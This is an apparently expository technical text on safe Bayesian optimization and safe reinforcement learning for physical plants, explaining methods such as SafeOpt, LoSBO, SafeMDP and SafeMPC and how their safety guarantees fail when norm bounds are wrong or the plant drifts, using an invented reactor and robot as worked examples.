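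The kernel can be wrong too. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues used the correct norm but a length scale four times too long, which corresponds to a much smoother function than the real one. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% of runs on the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because an average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are far above 1%. A length scale five times too short slowed the search instead.

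For some errors in the length scale, no norm bound is large enough. Suppose the invented plant's margin is a single smooth bump with a length scale of 2. Under the kernel with a length scale of 4, that curve has no finite norm, so any value the engineers choose for $B$ is too low.

Stenger and colleagues, whose September 2026 review covers 110 papers on tuning real hardware, found that many studies of safe Bayesian optimization fix the length scale and the model's other hyperparameters before the search starts, partly because Wischnewski and colleagues reported safety violations in 2019 that they traced to wrong hyperparameters. Holding these values constant prevents a few misleading readings from narrowing the intervals during a search, but the initial values may still be wrong. Stenger and colleagues note that it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function. Most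 studies cautiously use a short length scale and a kernel suited to fairly rough functions.

Many of these hardware searches succeeded with a constant multiplier. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that such algorithms are cautious in practice but do not guarantee that every trial is safe. Such caution may be enough for a robot that can survive a fall, but not for a reactor.

### Computing the multiplier

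Real-β-SafeOpt is the name that Fiedler and colleagues give to SafeOpt with a multiplier that is both proven and easy to compute:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sigma_n}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(I + \frac{K_t}{\sigma_n^2}\right) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

Here $R$ is again the noise bound, and $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values. The determinant measures how much information the actual readings provide. It replaces the earlier formula's $\gamma$, which is hard to calculate. The researchers claim no new mathematics, since the algorithm and the bound already existed. Real-β-SafeOpt with the true norm had no unsafe trials on the function where the constant 2 had led to unsafe trials in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

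The formula with $\gamma$ requires a regression noise variance of at least 1, but the variance on the invented plant is 0.01, so the multiplier of 4.9 was too small. With the same norm bound of 4.5, the valid formula gives a multiplier of 7.8 after the first reading, and SafeOpt can then certify only feed rates from 2.6 to 5.4, instead of 2 to 6.

Real-β-SafeOpt still needs the right kernel, a noise bound and a norm bound. Several researchers have tried to estimate the norm from data. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, sample a function at ever denser sets of points and compute the smallest norm consistent with each set. These values rise towards the true norm. For sufficiently smooth functions, theory predicts the shape of that rise, so the limit can be estimated by fitting a curve. The method requires noise-free readings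 and safe access to the whole range, which a simulator can provide but a plant with unknown unsafe settings cannot.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates the norm during the search. It also treats the norm as local, since the norm can be smaller in one region than over the whole range, which allows faster exploration there. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach further. At each trial, its algorithm generates many random functions that fit the readings and uses a value near the top of their norms as the bound. The proof assumes that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as theirs. Users choose the range of the random coefficients, so they still have to judge how irregular the plant might be. A plant with an unusually sharp hot spot could have a norm far above all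 the simulated ones.

### Safety without a norm bound

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. Engineers supply a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a limit $E$ on how far any reading can be from the truth. Fiedler and colleagues then enlarge the certified set directly from the latest reading:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \big\{x \in D : y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge 0\big\}$$

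The true margin at $x_{t-1}$ is at least $y_{t-1} - E$, and it can fall by at most $L\,d(x_{t-1},x)$ between $x_{t-1}$ and $x$. If both limits are correct, every trial is safe with certainty. The Gaussian process only determines which certified setting to try next, so a poor kernel or multiplier can waste trials but cannot make them unsafe.

Suppose readings on the invented plant are never off by more than 0.2, or two degrees. The reading of 1.5 at a feed rate of 4 then guarantees a margin of at least 1.3, which is enough to move the feed rate by $1.3/0.5 = 2.6$ units in either direction. LoSBO therefore certifies feed rates from 1.4 to 6.6, a much wider range than Real-β-SafeOpt allows.

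The guarantee requires that the noise never exceed the assumed limit. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, about one reading in 44 overstates the margin by more than 0.2. LoSBO does not average readings to reduce such errors, and a single bad reading can cause it to permanently certify an unsafe setting as safe.

Even a correct limit can cause false alarms. At a setting whose true margin is almost zero, noise can push the reading below zero and trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling $E$ where this matters, which guarantees that readings at newly certified settings are not negative. On the invented plant, doubling $E$ would shrink the certified range to settings between 1.8 and 6.2.

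In simulations with 20 trials per run, LoSBO had no unsafe trials, as the proof guarantees when both limits are correct. Its final performance was 90.9%, compared with 82.5% for Real-β-SafeOpt with the true norm. About one run in 5,000 failed to start. However, LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding a near-optimal setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly on some unusual functions, although they did not encounter one.

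*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends the method to several constraints and applies it to a controller that steers a real test vehicle along a planned path.

A Lipschitz constant is easy to interpret, but engineers still have to find one. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physics or a detailed simulation. Estimating it from trials on the plant is circular, because those trials would themselves have to be safe. Stenger and colleagues also warn that finding a valid limit is not trivial.

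### Unusual noise and sampled functions

The usual formulas for $\beta_t$ assume that very large measurement errors are extremely rare and that the same noise limit applies at every setting, but some sensors violate both assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) replaces the noise term with a bound from simulation. Before each trial, a computer draws many errors from a model of the sensor and uses the largest absolute value as the bound. For one safety function, 71 draws are enough at the first trial for 99.9% confidence that the next error has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the bound, and later trials need more draws.

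In one example with heavy-tailed noise that depends on the setting, a standard method made an unsafe trial and a new method did not. The comparison favours the new method, because the researchers gave the standard one a noise level of 0.00001, far below the actual noise. The example shows that a wrong noise model can cause an unsafe trial, but not how often this happens with a reasonable estimate. The new method also completed 200 trials on a simulated robot arm without a violation. It still needs a known norm and a noise model that a computer can sample from.

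*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs neither a norm bound nor a Lipschitz constant. Users choose basic shapes and a probability distribution for the shapes' weights, which together describe the functions they consider plausible. The computer generates many such functions, adjusts each to fit the readings, and uses the lowest and highest values at every setting as the confidence bounds. A setting is safe to try if even the lowest function has enough margin there. The shapes can include sudden jumps, which no Lipschitz constant allows.

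With 1,000 possible settings, the basic version of the method needed 21,338 random functions, of which only 41 touched the edge of the band. A refined version counts the functions that determine the band and uses that count to calculate how many it needs, which was 674 for its final band.

The researchers tested the method on a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to keep upright. None of the 20 trials broke the angle limits, and the final controller reduced the pendulum's swings. The guarantee is much weaker than this result, because it applies to each trial separately with 90% probability, which allows an average of about two unsafe trials in 20. It also assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. The researchers leave the effect of a wrong distribution to future work.

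### Wrong assumptions and expired ones

A norm bound, length scale, Lipschitz constant or noise limit can be wrong from the first day, whereas drift can invalidate a conclusion that was correct when the algorithm reached it. Suppose the invented reactor overheats at a feed rate of 6.6, which LoSBO certified from a margin reading of 1.5 at a feed rate of 4. The margin may fall faster than 0.5 per unit of feed rate, in which case 6.6 was never safe. Or the cooling surfaces may have fouled for a year, reducing the margin everywhere by 0.02 a week, or about 1.0 in total. In that case the limit of 0.5 per unit is still correct, but the reading at 4, though accurate when the operators took it, is out of date.

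Operators can look for the cause by repeating the reading at 4. If the new reading is about 0.5, the margin has drifted and the old readings overstate it. If it is still close to 1.5, the likely cause is a wrong Lipschitz constant or noise limit. But the reading at 4 would also stay the same after a change that affects only high feed rates, such as a new hot spot in the reactor.

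## Safe reinforcement learning and the need for a way back

SafeOpt and LoSBO treat a trial as one choice with one margin. If the operators of the invented plant dislike the result at one feed rate, they go back to a feed rate of 4. Many systems do not allow such an easy return. A robot's next position depends on its present one, and a controller that adjusts a reactor every minute has to start from the temperature its last adjustment produced.

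Reinforcement learning describes such a system by its state $s$ at each moment and the action $a$ that helps determine the next state. A state can be within every limit and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the reactor is ten degrees below its limit with the coolant valve fully open, and the temperature keeps rising because the reaction releases heat faster than the coolant removes it. The margin is 1.0, but every available action ends in overheating. A safe exploration algorithm has to avoid this state as strictly as an overheated one. It therefore requires returnability of each state it visits, meaning that a safe path leads from that state back to a set of states known to be safe.

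### Safe, reachable and returnable states

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to systems that move from state to state. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, works on a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, the actions available in each, and a rule for what happens next. SafeMDP assumes that the list is finite and that the rule $s' = F(s,a)$ is known and deterministic. Only the safety function $g(s)$ is unknown, and a Gaussian process estimates it from noisy readings.

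Let $S$ be a set of states that the system can already visit safely. A new state must pass three tests to join $S$. The first is that its margin must follow from the margins inside $S$ by the Lipschitz step from SafeOpt's theorem. Let $R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S)$ denote the set of states that pass this first test.

The system must be able to get there from $S$ in one move:

$$R^{\text{reach}}(S) = S \cup \{s : s = F(s',a) \ \text{for some } s' \in S \text{ and some action } a\}$$

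And it must be able to get back. The states that can enter a target set $\bar S$ in one move, starting from some set $W$ of safe states, are

$$R^{\text{ret}}(W, \bar S) = \bar S \cup \{s \in W : F(s,a) \in \bar S \ \text{for some action } a\}$$

Repeating this operation until it adds nothing gives $\bar R^{\text{ret}}(W,\bar S)$, the states with a return path of any length that stays inside $W$. One step of safe exploration can add only the states in the intersection:

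$$R_\varepsilon(S) = R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S) \,\cap\, R^{\text{reach}}(S) \,\cap\, \bar R^{\text{ret}}\big(R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S),\, S\big)$$

Because $g$ is unknown, SafeMDP uses the lower confidence bound $\ell_t$ instead. In each round it computes the set $S_t$ of states whose margins pass the first test, then the smaller set $\hat S_t$ of states that pass all three. It visits only states in $\hat S_t$ and looks for expanders there, as SafeOpt does in its own safe set. It picks the expander with the widest confidence interval, travels there by the shortest safe path and takes a reading. It has no potential maximizers, because it aims to map the safe region, not to find the best point in it. The search ends when no expander has an interval wider than $\varepsilon$.

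### A trench with one ramp

Consider an inspection robot in a flooded basement with six positions. A, B and C form a walkway, and D, E and F form a trench beside it:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| D | E | F |

The robot can move both ways along the walkway, the trench, and the ramp that joins C and F. It can also drop from A to D or from B to E, but it cannot climb back up either drop. The safety margin, in centimetres, is the depth of water the robot tolerates minus the actual depth. This margin changes by at most 5 cm between neighbouring positions. The initial safe set contains only A.

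Suppose the readings at A give a lower bound of 12 cm. That is enough for $12/5 = 2.4$ moves, so every position except F, which is three moves away, passes the first test. The robot can reach B and D in one move. From B it can return to A. From D it can go only to E. From E it can go only back to D or on to F, which might be too deep. D is therefore a safe dead end, and only B joins the set.

| Latest reading (lower bound) | Safe margin | Reachable in one move | Returnable | Passes all three |
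|---|---|---|---|---|
| at A (12 cm) | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, D | A, B, C | A, B |
| at B (9 cm) | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| at C (7 cm) | all six | all six | all six | all six |

The reading at C has a lower bound of 7 cm, which covers the one move to F, so F is safe. The robot can then leave the trench by the ramp, which adds D and E to the set even though the robot has learned nothing new about the water there. If the lower bound at C had been only 3 cm, F would have stayed uncertified and the robot would never have entered the trench.

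### Why the robot can always get home

Like SafeOpt's theorem, SafeMDP's assumes that the confidence bounds and the Lipschitz constant are valid. If they are, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every state the system visits has a margin of at least zero, and after a finite number of readings the algorithm has certified every state that repeated steps of $R_\varepsilon$ could add.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that a way back always exists by joining paths end to end. Any state in $\hat S_t$ has a path through $S_t$ to some state in $\hat S_{t-1}$, which has a path to $\hat S_{t-2}$, and so on down to the initial safe set. The sets never shrink, so the whole route lies in $S_t$. On a changing system, the route would have to end in a set that will still be safe on arrival.

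SafeMDP uses the certified route as its backup policy, so it doesn't need a specially designed one. The proof assumes that each action on the route leads to exactly the state given by the known rule $F$. It also assumes that the initial safe set contains a path between any two of its states. This is trivially true if the set is a single state in which the system can stay.

Turchetta and colleagues tested the algorithm on satellite elevation data from Mars, covering 120 by 70 metres with one state per square metre. The simulated rover could be damaged on slopes steeper than 30 degrees, so they set the safety limit at 25. Because the danger depends on the direction of travel, they added an intermediate state for every action. The map contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

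Within 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return test never attempted a steep slope but soon reached a position with no safe path to its next target. A version that checked for return paths but treated the terrain as flat crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. A version without expanders stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area. The comparison shows what each component contributes, but only on one map. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the model to the terrain to get both safety and useful exploration, and they fixed the confidence multiplier at 2.

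### Regions that a controller never leaves

Few machines have a short list of states and perfectly predictable transitions between them. A reactor's temperature and concentrations vary continuously, and engineers know only roughly how they respond to the controls. For such systems, engineers can use control theory to certify a whole region at once, without searching for a path from each state.

The region of attraction of a controller is a set of states from which the controller always brings the system to a target state without leaving the set. Engineers can prove that a region has this property with a Lyapunov function $v(x)$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If $F$ gives the next state and the policy $\pi$ chooses the action, the condition is

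$$v\big(F(x,\pi(x))\big) < v(x) \quad \text{for every } x \ne 0 \text{ with } v(x) \le c$$

The target here is $x = 0$. Every step lowers $v$, so a trajectory that starts in the region $v(x) \le c$ never leaves it. Checking one step from every state in the region is therefore enough to show that the system will return to the target.

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) applied this test to a partly unknown system with a fixed controller, and learned the region's size by experiment without leaving it. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues let the controller improve as well. They started from an approximate physical model, learned its error with a Gaussian process, and required the condition to hold even for the worst next state within the confidence bounds.

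Let $x$ be a reactor's deviation from its target temperature in degrees, and let $v(x) = x^2$. Suppose the model predicts that a deviation of 10 will be followed by one of 8, give or take 1.5. The worst case is 9.5, and $9.5^2 \approx 90$ is less than 100, so the state passes. At 20, where the model has fewer data, it predicts that the next deviation will be 17, give or take 4. The worst case is 21, which is farther from the target than 20, so the certified region must stop short of 20. If further readings reduce the error there to 2, the worst case becomes 19. The region can then extend to 20, provided all the states in between also pass.

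A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid and ask for a little more than a decrease. If no state is farther than $\tau$ from a grid point, it is enough that at every grid point in the region

$$u_n(x) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau$$

where $u_n(x)$ is the upper bound on $v$ at the next state after $n$ readings, and $L_{\Delta v}$ combines the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and $v$. A finer grid reduces the extra requirement but takes longer to check, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

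In each round, the algorithm adjusts the policy, finds the largest $c$ for which the test succeeds, and measures the system at the state and action with the widest confidence interval among those sure to keep the next state inside the region. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the certified region always lies within the true region of attraction of the current policy. Under further assumptions about the unknown error, the certified region also grows as far as the Lyapunov function and the required accuracy allow.

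The backup policy is the current policy, which takes over whenever an exploratory action could carry the system across the boundary. The policy changes during learning, but each version is certified for its own region. Learning starts from an initial policy, and the proof assumes that this policy stabilizes the system in some small region around the target. Engineers also have to supply the Lyapunov function. For a mechanical system, its energy is often a good candidate.

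Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright. The motor is too weak to recover the rod beyond a certain angle. The approximate model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 readings, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region, and the pendulum never fell. But they fixed the multiplier at 2, so the confidence bounds hold for each state separately and not for the whole region at once.

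The exploration analysis also assumes the algorithm can take its next reading anywhere in the safe region. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the method relies on someone resetting the system by hand at every time step.

### Plans that end in a safe set

Model predictive control avoids the grid by certifying only the path the system is about to take. At every step, the controller uses a model of the system to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, and plans again from the new state. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) adds the condition that every plan end in a terminal safe set, $X_{\text{safe}}$, where a known controller $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ can keep the system indefinitely.

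Their algorithm, SafeMPC, predicts a set of possible states for each future step. The first set, $R_0$, contains only the present state. Each later set $R_{i+1}$ is an ellipsoid large enough to contain every state that could follow from $R_i$, given the confidence bounds on the dynamics and the errors of the approximation. For a plan of $T$ steps, SafeMPC requires

$$R_i \subset X \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, T-1, \qquad R_T \subset X_{\text{safe}}$$

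where $X$ is the set of states within the safety limits. The actions must respect their own limits too.

SafeMPC may fail to find a valid new plan because new data shifts the predictions or the optimizer runs out of time. It then continues with the plan it already has. Suppose a reactor controller makes a four-minute plan to raise the feed rate, hold it, lower it, and lower it again, ending near the long-proven rate of 4. It raises the rate, but a minute later it can't find a new plan. It follows the remaining three steps and then switches to $\pi_{\text{safe}}$, unless it finds a valid new plan along the way.

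The safety proof follows the same steps. If the system starts in $X_{\text{safe}}$, it has a safe option from the beginning. Each new plan includes a route back, and if no new plan is found, the previous route remains valid. Koller and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system stays within its limits at every step.

The backup policy therefore consists of the unused part of the last valid plan and the controller $\pi_{\text{safe}}$. The proof assumes that once the system is in $X_{\text{safe}}$, this controller keeps it there despite any errors in the model. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that such a set and controller are difficult to find for general systems. In their pendulum simulation, they used a cautious approximation of the true region of attraction, which is available in a simulator but not for an unfamiliar plant.

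In that simulation, the requirement to return to the safe set also limited how much the system could learn. The researchers measured how much the readings revealed about the dynamics when plans had one to five steps. With one step, the pendulum could go only one move beyond the safe set, and learning soon levelled off. Four steps worked best. With five, uncertainty accumulated over so many predictions that few plans could guarantee a return, and exploration became too cautious, especially at the start.

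Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use the return check to filter a neural network's actions. Before each action, the filter, or shield, predicts what would happen if the system took that action and then followed a simple backup controller for $N$ steps. If the system would very probably stay safe and end in a set that it never leaves under the backup controller, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. The network can be arbitrarily complex because the proof depends only on the model and the backup controller. As in SafeMPC, the proof assumes that the backup controller and this set are available from the start.

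The shielded system committed some violations early in training, before the dynamics model had enough data for reliable confidence bounds, but by the end it committed none in any of ten simulated tasks. In the hardest task, a one-legged hopping robot, the set around the backup controller was so small that the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for not falling, but the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the quality of the backup controller and the size of its set.

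### Testing a policy on many possible systems

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, replaces the worst case over all plausible dynamics with a finite number of candidates. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ complete versions of the dynamics, $F^1, \dots, F^M$, from the Gaussian process before learning begins. After each episode, which is a run of fixed length $T$, it updates the confidence bounds and clips any part of a candidate that lies outside them. It then chooses the policy for the next episode by solving

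$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi, \mu_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, F^m) \le d - \Delta \ \text{ for all } m, \qquad J_\sigma(\pi, \mu_n) \ge d_\sigma$$

$J_r$ is the expected reward under the average model $\mu_n$, and $J_c$ is the expected total cost, which must stay below the limit $d$ by a margin $\Delta$ in every candidate system. $J_\sigma$ is the uncertainty along the trajectory the policy would follow. SBSRL requires a minimum $J_\sigma$, so the system explores only when the most rewarding policy would yield too little information. When no safe policy meets that minimum, little is left to learn, and SBSRL stops with a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach by safe steps.

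The guarantee on expected cost rests on at least one candidate being close to the real system everywhere. If the two never differ by more than $\zeta$ in any state variable, their expected costs differ by at most

$$\Delta = \zeta\sqrt{k}\;\frac{T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

where $k$ is the number of state variables, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost of a single step and $\sigma_w$ the size of the random disturbances. A policy that respects the reduced limit in all candidates therefore respects the full limit in reality. Doubling the length of an episode quadruples the reserve.

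To have such a candidate with probability at least $1-\delta$, SBSRL needs

$$M \ \ge\ \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-k(B^2/2 + \varphi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

where $B$ bounds the norm of the model's error and $\varphi(\zeta)$ grows as the required match becomes closer. This number can be enormous. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a norm bound of 4.5, it is at least 75,000 for one state variable and almost two billion for two, even with $\varphi$ set to zero.

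The experiments used 30 candidate systems. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL kept within its cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the limit only to the average model violated it in both tasks, so even a few candidates add protection. But 30 was chosen for practical reasons, and the theorem does not support that choice. The main experiments also drew fresh randomness at every time step instead of following complete candidate systems, and the theory does not cover this either. In a separate comparison, one of three sampling methods led to small violations on the cart task.

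The researchers then used an ensemble of five neural networks to drive a remote-controlled race car around a barrier of tyres, at 60 control decisions per second. They first recorded 25,000 transitions, single steps from one state to the next, under a safe but mediocre policy. Over 75 further episodes, repeated with three random seeds, the car improved on that policy and stayed within its limit, which allowed light contact with the tyres. The researchers describe this version as a heuristic to which the theorems do not apply.

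SBSRL has no backup policy to take over during an episode. Its proof assumes that at least one policy is safe under every system initially considered plausible, so the algorithm always has a safe policy to choose for the next episode. The cost limit covers only the $T$ steps of an episode, so a policy may satisfy it and still finish in a state with no safe continuation. The way back is a manual reset between episodes, which the crew would have to do at a plant. The researchers call this reset difficult to implement in practice.

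SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, also works in episodes and limits expected cost, but it has a backup that can take over partway through an episode, a cautious policy trained beforehand on recorded data or in a simulator. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the further cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy, and compares the total with the limit. With a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 6, exploration continues if the forecast is 3, but the cautious policy takes over if it is 4.5.

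The proof requires that, from every state, the cautious policy's expected cost be no higher than that of the best policy that satisfies the limit. This is a strong requirement because it includes states that the cautious policy would never have entered by itself and where it may never have been tested.

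## Where the proofs assume that nothing changes

The safety proofs for SafeOpt, SafeMDP and related algorithms write the margin as $g(x)$, without a date. Adding one shows which steps need the stationarity assumption. Let $g_t(x)$ be the margin at setting $x$ at the time of trial $t$. If a certified setting $z$ brings a new setting $x$ into the certified set, SafeOpt's safety argument becomes

$$0 \le \ell_t(z) - L\,d(z,x) \le g_t(z) - L\,d(z,x) \le g_t(x)$$

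The first inequality compares stored numbers, so it holds whatever the plant does. The last inequality holds as long as the Lipschitz constant $L$ is valid for the current function. Fouling that lowers the margin equally everywhere leaves every slope unchanged, so it does not affect this inequality. Drift breaks the proof at the middle inequality, which requires the stored lower bound at $z$ to be no higher than today's margin at $z$.

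### Bounds on one fixed function

The lower bound comes from a lemma about a single function. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the lemma makes no probabilistic assumption about the function, so even an adversary could have chosen it, provided its norm stays within the limit. But if the function can change between readings, the lemma no longer applies, even if every version stays within that limit.

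Treating drift as extra noise does not help, because the lemma requires errors that average zero. An old reading equals today's margin, plus noise, plus the amount the margin has fallen since. On a plant that is wearing out, that last amount is always positive, so the old readings are all biased upward, and averaging more of them does not remove the bias.

SafeOpt makes the problem worse by intersecting each new confidence interval with all the earlier ones. If the true value stays fixed and every interval contains it, the intersection does too. But if the plant drifts, every interval can be correct on its own date and the intersection still be wrong. Suppose the interval at a feed rate of 5 runs from 0.8 to 1.4 in spring, when the margin is 1.0, and from 0.3 to 0.9 in autumn, when the margin is 0.6. The intersection runs from 0.8 to 0.9, so SafeOpt overstates the autumn margin by at least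 0.2. SafeOpt is also unlikely to measure this setting again, because it tries the candidate with the widest interval and this one is now very narrow.

With more drift, the next interval might run from −0.2 to 0.4, which does not overlap the interval from 0.8 to 0.9. An empty intersection shows that some assumption has failed, but the published algorithm does not check for one. A program that stores the highest lower bound so far would keep 0.8 and continue.

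Berkenkamp and colleagues intersect the intervals so that the certified set never shrinks, because their proof of near-optimality depends on this. Turchetta and colleagues do so in SafeMDP for the same reason.

### Settings that stay certified

A certified set that never shrinks is an advantage while the plant stays the same, because the search keeps every setting it has certified. If the plant changes, however, any settings that become unsafe will remain certified.

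If a setting at the edge of the certified set has a true margin of 0.3, or three degrees, on day 0, and fouling lowers the margin by 0.05 a day, then the margin after $d$ days is $0.3 - 0.05d$. It reaches zero on day 6, and by day 20 the reactor would run seven degrees above its limit at this setting. SafeOpt would still certify the setting, because the certificate depends only on a stored lower bound at a neighbouring setting, the distance to it and a Lipschitz constant, none of which has changed.

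Settings at the edge of the safe region often have the smallest safety margins, so they tend to become unsafe first when the plant changes. SafeOpt is also likely to try them because they tend to have the widest confidence intervals. The danger can continue after the search, since operators may run the recommended setting for months. Holzapfel and colleagues found that SafeOpt could fail on a changed quadcopter both during the search and after it had chosen a controller. Li and colleagues found unsafe settings in the set that SafeOpt had certified as safe for simulated gas compressors.

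The practical version of SafeOpt, which most experiments use, drops the intersection and recalculates the certified set in every round:

$$S_t = S_0 \cup \{x \in D : \mu_{t-1}(x) - \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x) \ge 0\}$$

This version can withdraw a certificate, but it may do so very late, because old readings count as much as new ones. Suppose ten readings at one setting average 0.3, and then a coolant pump loses part of its capacity and the margin there drops to −0.2. With a multiplier of 2, the lower bound is 0.24 before the change and still 0.19 after one new reading of −0.2. The setting loses its certificate only after the eleventh such reading, and the reactor overheats during all eleven trials.

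LoSBO has the same weakness as the original SafeOpt, because it never removes a setting.

Both versions of SafeOpt also keep the initial safe set $S_0$ permanently. In the original, the interval for each initial setting starts at $[0,\infty)$, so no later reading can push its lower bound below zero. In the practical version, the certified set includes $S_0$ by definition. The engineers of the invented plant chose a feed rate of 4 because it had been safe for years, but it may not stay safe if the plant changes.

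Li and colleagues constructed an example in which the initial safe set becomes unsafe. The example has two adjustable settings, and the safe region is a disc of radius 1 that moves away and returns every 50 time steps. Both SafeOpt and their own algorithm start from a single point. Their formula gives that point a safety margin of 0.91 at the start, −0.18 at step 30, 0.91 at step 100 and −0.18 at step 170, but SafeOpt treats it as safe throughout. Losing the initial safe set matters more than losing an ordinary certified setting, because operators would retreat to the initial set if they distrusted everything else.

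The search itself can cause some of the drift. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that every trial on a real robot takes time and causes wear. An algorithm that needs hundreds of trials to certify a region may therefore change the machine while measuring its margins.

### A way back to an older safe set

SafeMDP's return path passes through successively older certified sets to the initial safe set, so the evidence for the last part of the route can be the oldest. On a changing system, a robot retreating from danger may rely on older and older measurements as it goes.

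The route also depends on the rule that gives the next state for each action, which SafeMDP assumes is known and fixed. In the flooded basement, the inspection robot could enter the trench because the ramp from F to C offered a way out. Suppose the surface of the ramp washes away, so that the robot can still slide down but can no longer climb up. The water is no deeper than before and every margin SafeMDP has learned is still correct, but D, E and F have become a trap. SafeMDP would not detect this change because it measures only water depth.

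Methods based on control theory estimate the dynamics from data, but their proofs assume that the dynamics stay the same while the data accumulate. In the earlier reactor example, a deviation of 10 degrees from the target temperature would shrink to at most 9.5 at the next step, so the state belonged to the certified region. If a weakened pump lets the deviation grow to 10.5 instead, the old data still imply that it shrinks. SafeMPC has a similar problem when it falls back on its last valid plan, because that plan and the controller that takes over at its end may have been valid only before the plant changed.

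### How old readings make a model confidently wrong

The effect of old readings follows from the formula for the posterior mean, which is a weighted sum $\mu_{t-1}(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\,y_s$. The weights are the entries of the vector $(K_{t-1} + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_{t-1}(x)$. Each reading records the margin on its own date plus noise, $y_s = g_s(x_s) + \varepsilon_s$. Substituting this into the sum and subtracting today's margin splits the error into three parts:

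$$\mu_{t-1}(x) - g_t(x) = \underbrace{\sum_s w_s(x)\,g_t(x_s) - g_t(x)}_{\text{smoothing}} + \underbrace{\sum_s w_s(x)\,\varepsilon_s}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\sum_s w_s(x)\,\big[g_s(x_s) - g_t(x_s)\big]}_{\text{drift}}$$

Zhou and Shroff's proof in *No-Regret Algorithms for Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2021) uses the same split. The smoothing error would exist even with exact, current readings, because the model has to infer the margin at $x$ from the margins at other settings. The usual bound, $\beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$, covers the smoothing and noise errors but not the drift error, to which each old reading adds its weight times the change in the margin since the operators took it.

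Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, call this the stale data problem. They adapt Zhou and Shroff's result to the dynamics of a system that changes from one episode to the next. For a safety function with one reading per trial, their lemma takes the following form. If the model uses only the readings from trial $m$ onwards, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every setting and every trial,

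$$|g_t(x) - \mu_{m:t-1}(x)| \ \le\ \beta_t\,\sigma_{m:t-1}(x) \;+\; \xi_{t-m}\sum_{s=m}^{t-1}\|g_{s+1} - g_s\|_k$$

$$\xi_p = \frac{2\,k_{\max}\sqrt{p\,(1+\sigma_n^2)\,\gamma_p}}{\sigma_n^2}$$

The subscript $m{:}t-1$ means that the model uses the readings from trials $m$ through $t-1$. The sum adds the RKHS norms of all the changes since trial $m$. The coefficient $\xi_p$ depends on the number of retained readings $p$, the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, the most information $\gamma_p$ that $p$ readings could give, and the largest value $k_{\max}$ of $k(x,x)$, which is 1 for the invented plant. If nothing has changed, the sum is zero and the ordinary confidence bound remains.

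More data therefore usually reduces $\sigma$, but it also lengthens the period over which drift accumulates and increases $\xi_p$. A model that keeps all its readings has to allow for every change since the first reading.

The posterior variance reflects none of this. Its formula uses the settings the operators tried and the noise level, but not the dates or values of the readings. Ten readings that agree and ten that steadily fall give the same variance if the operators took them at the same settings. Iten and colleagues explain that the variance reflects only statistical uncertainty about a function that stays the same, so it can be small while the true error is large.

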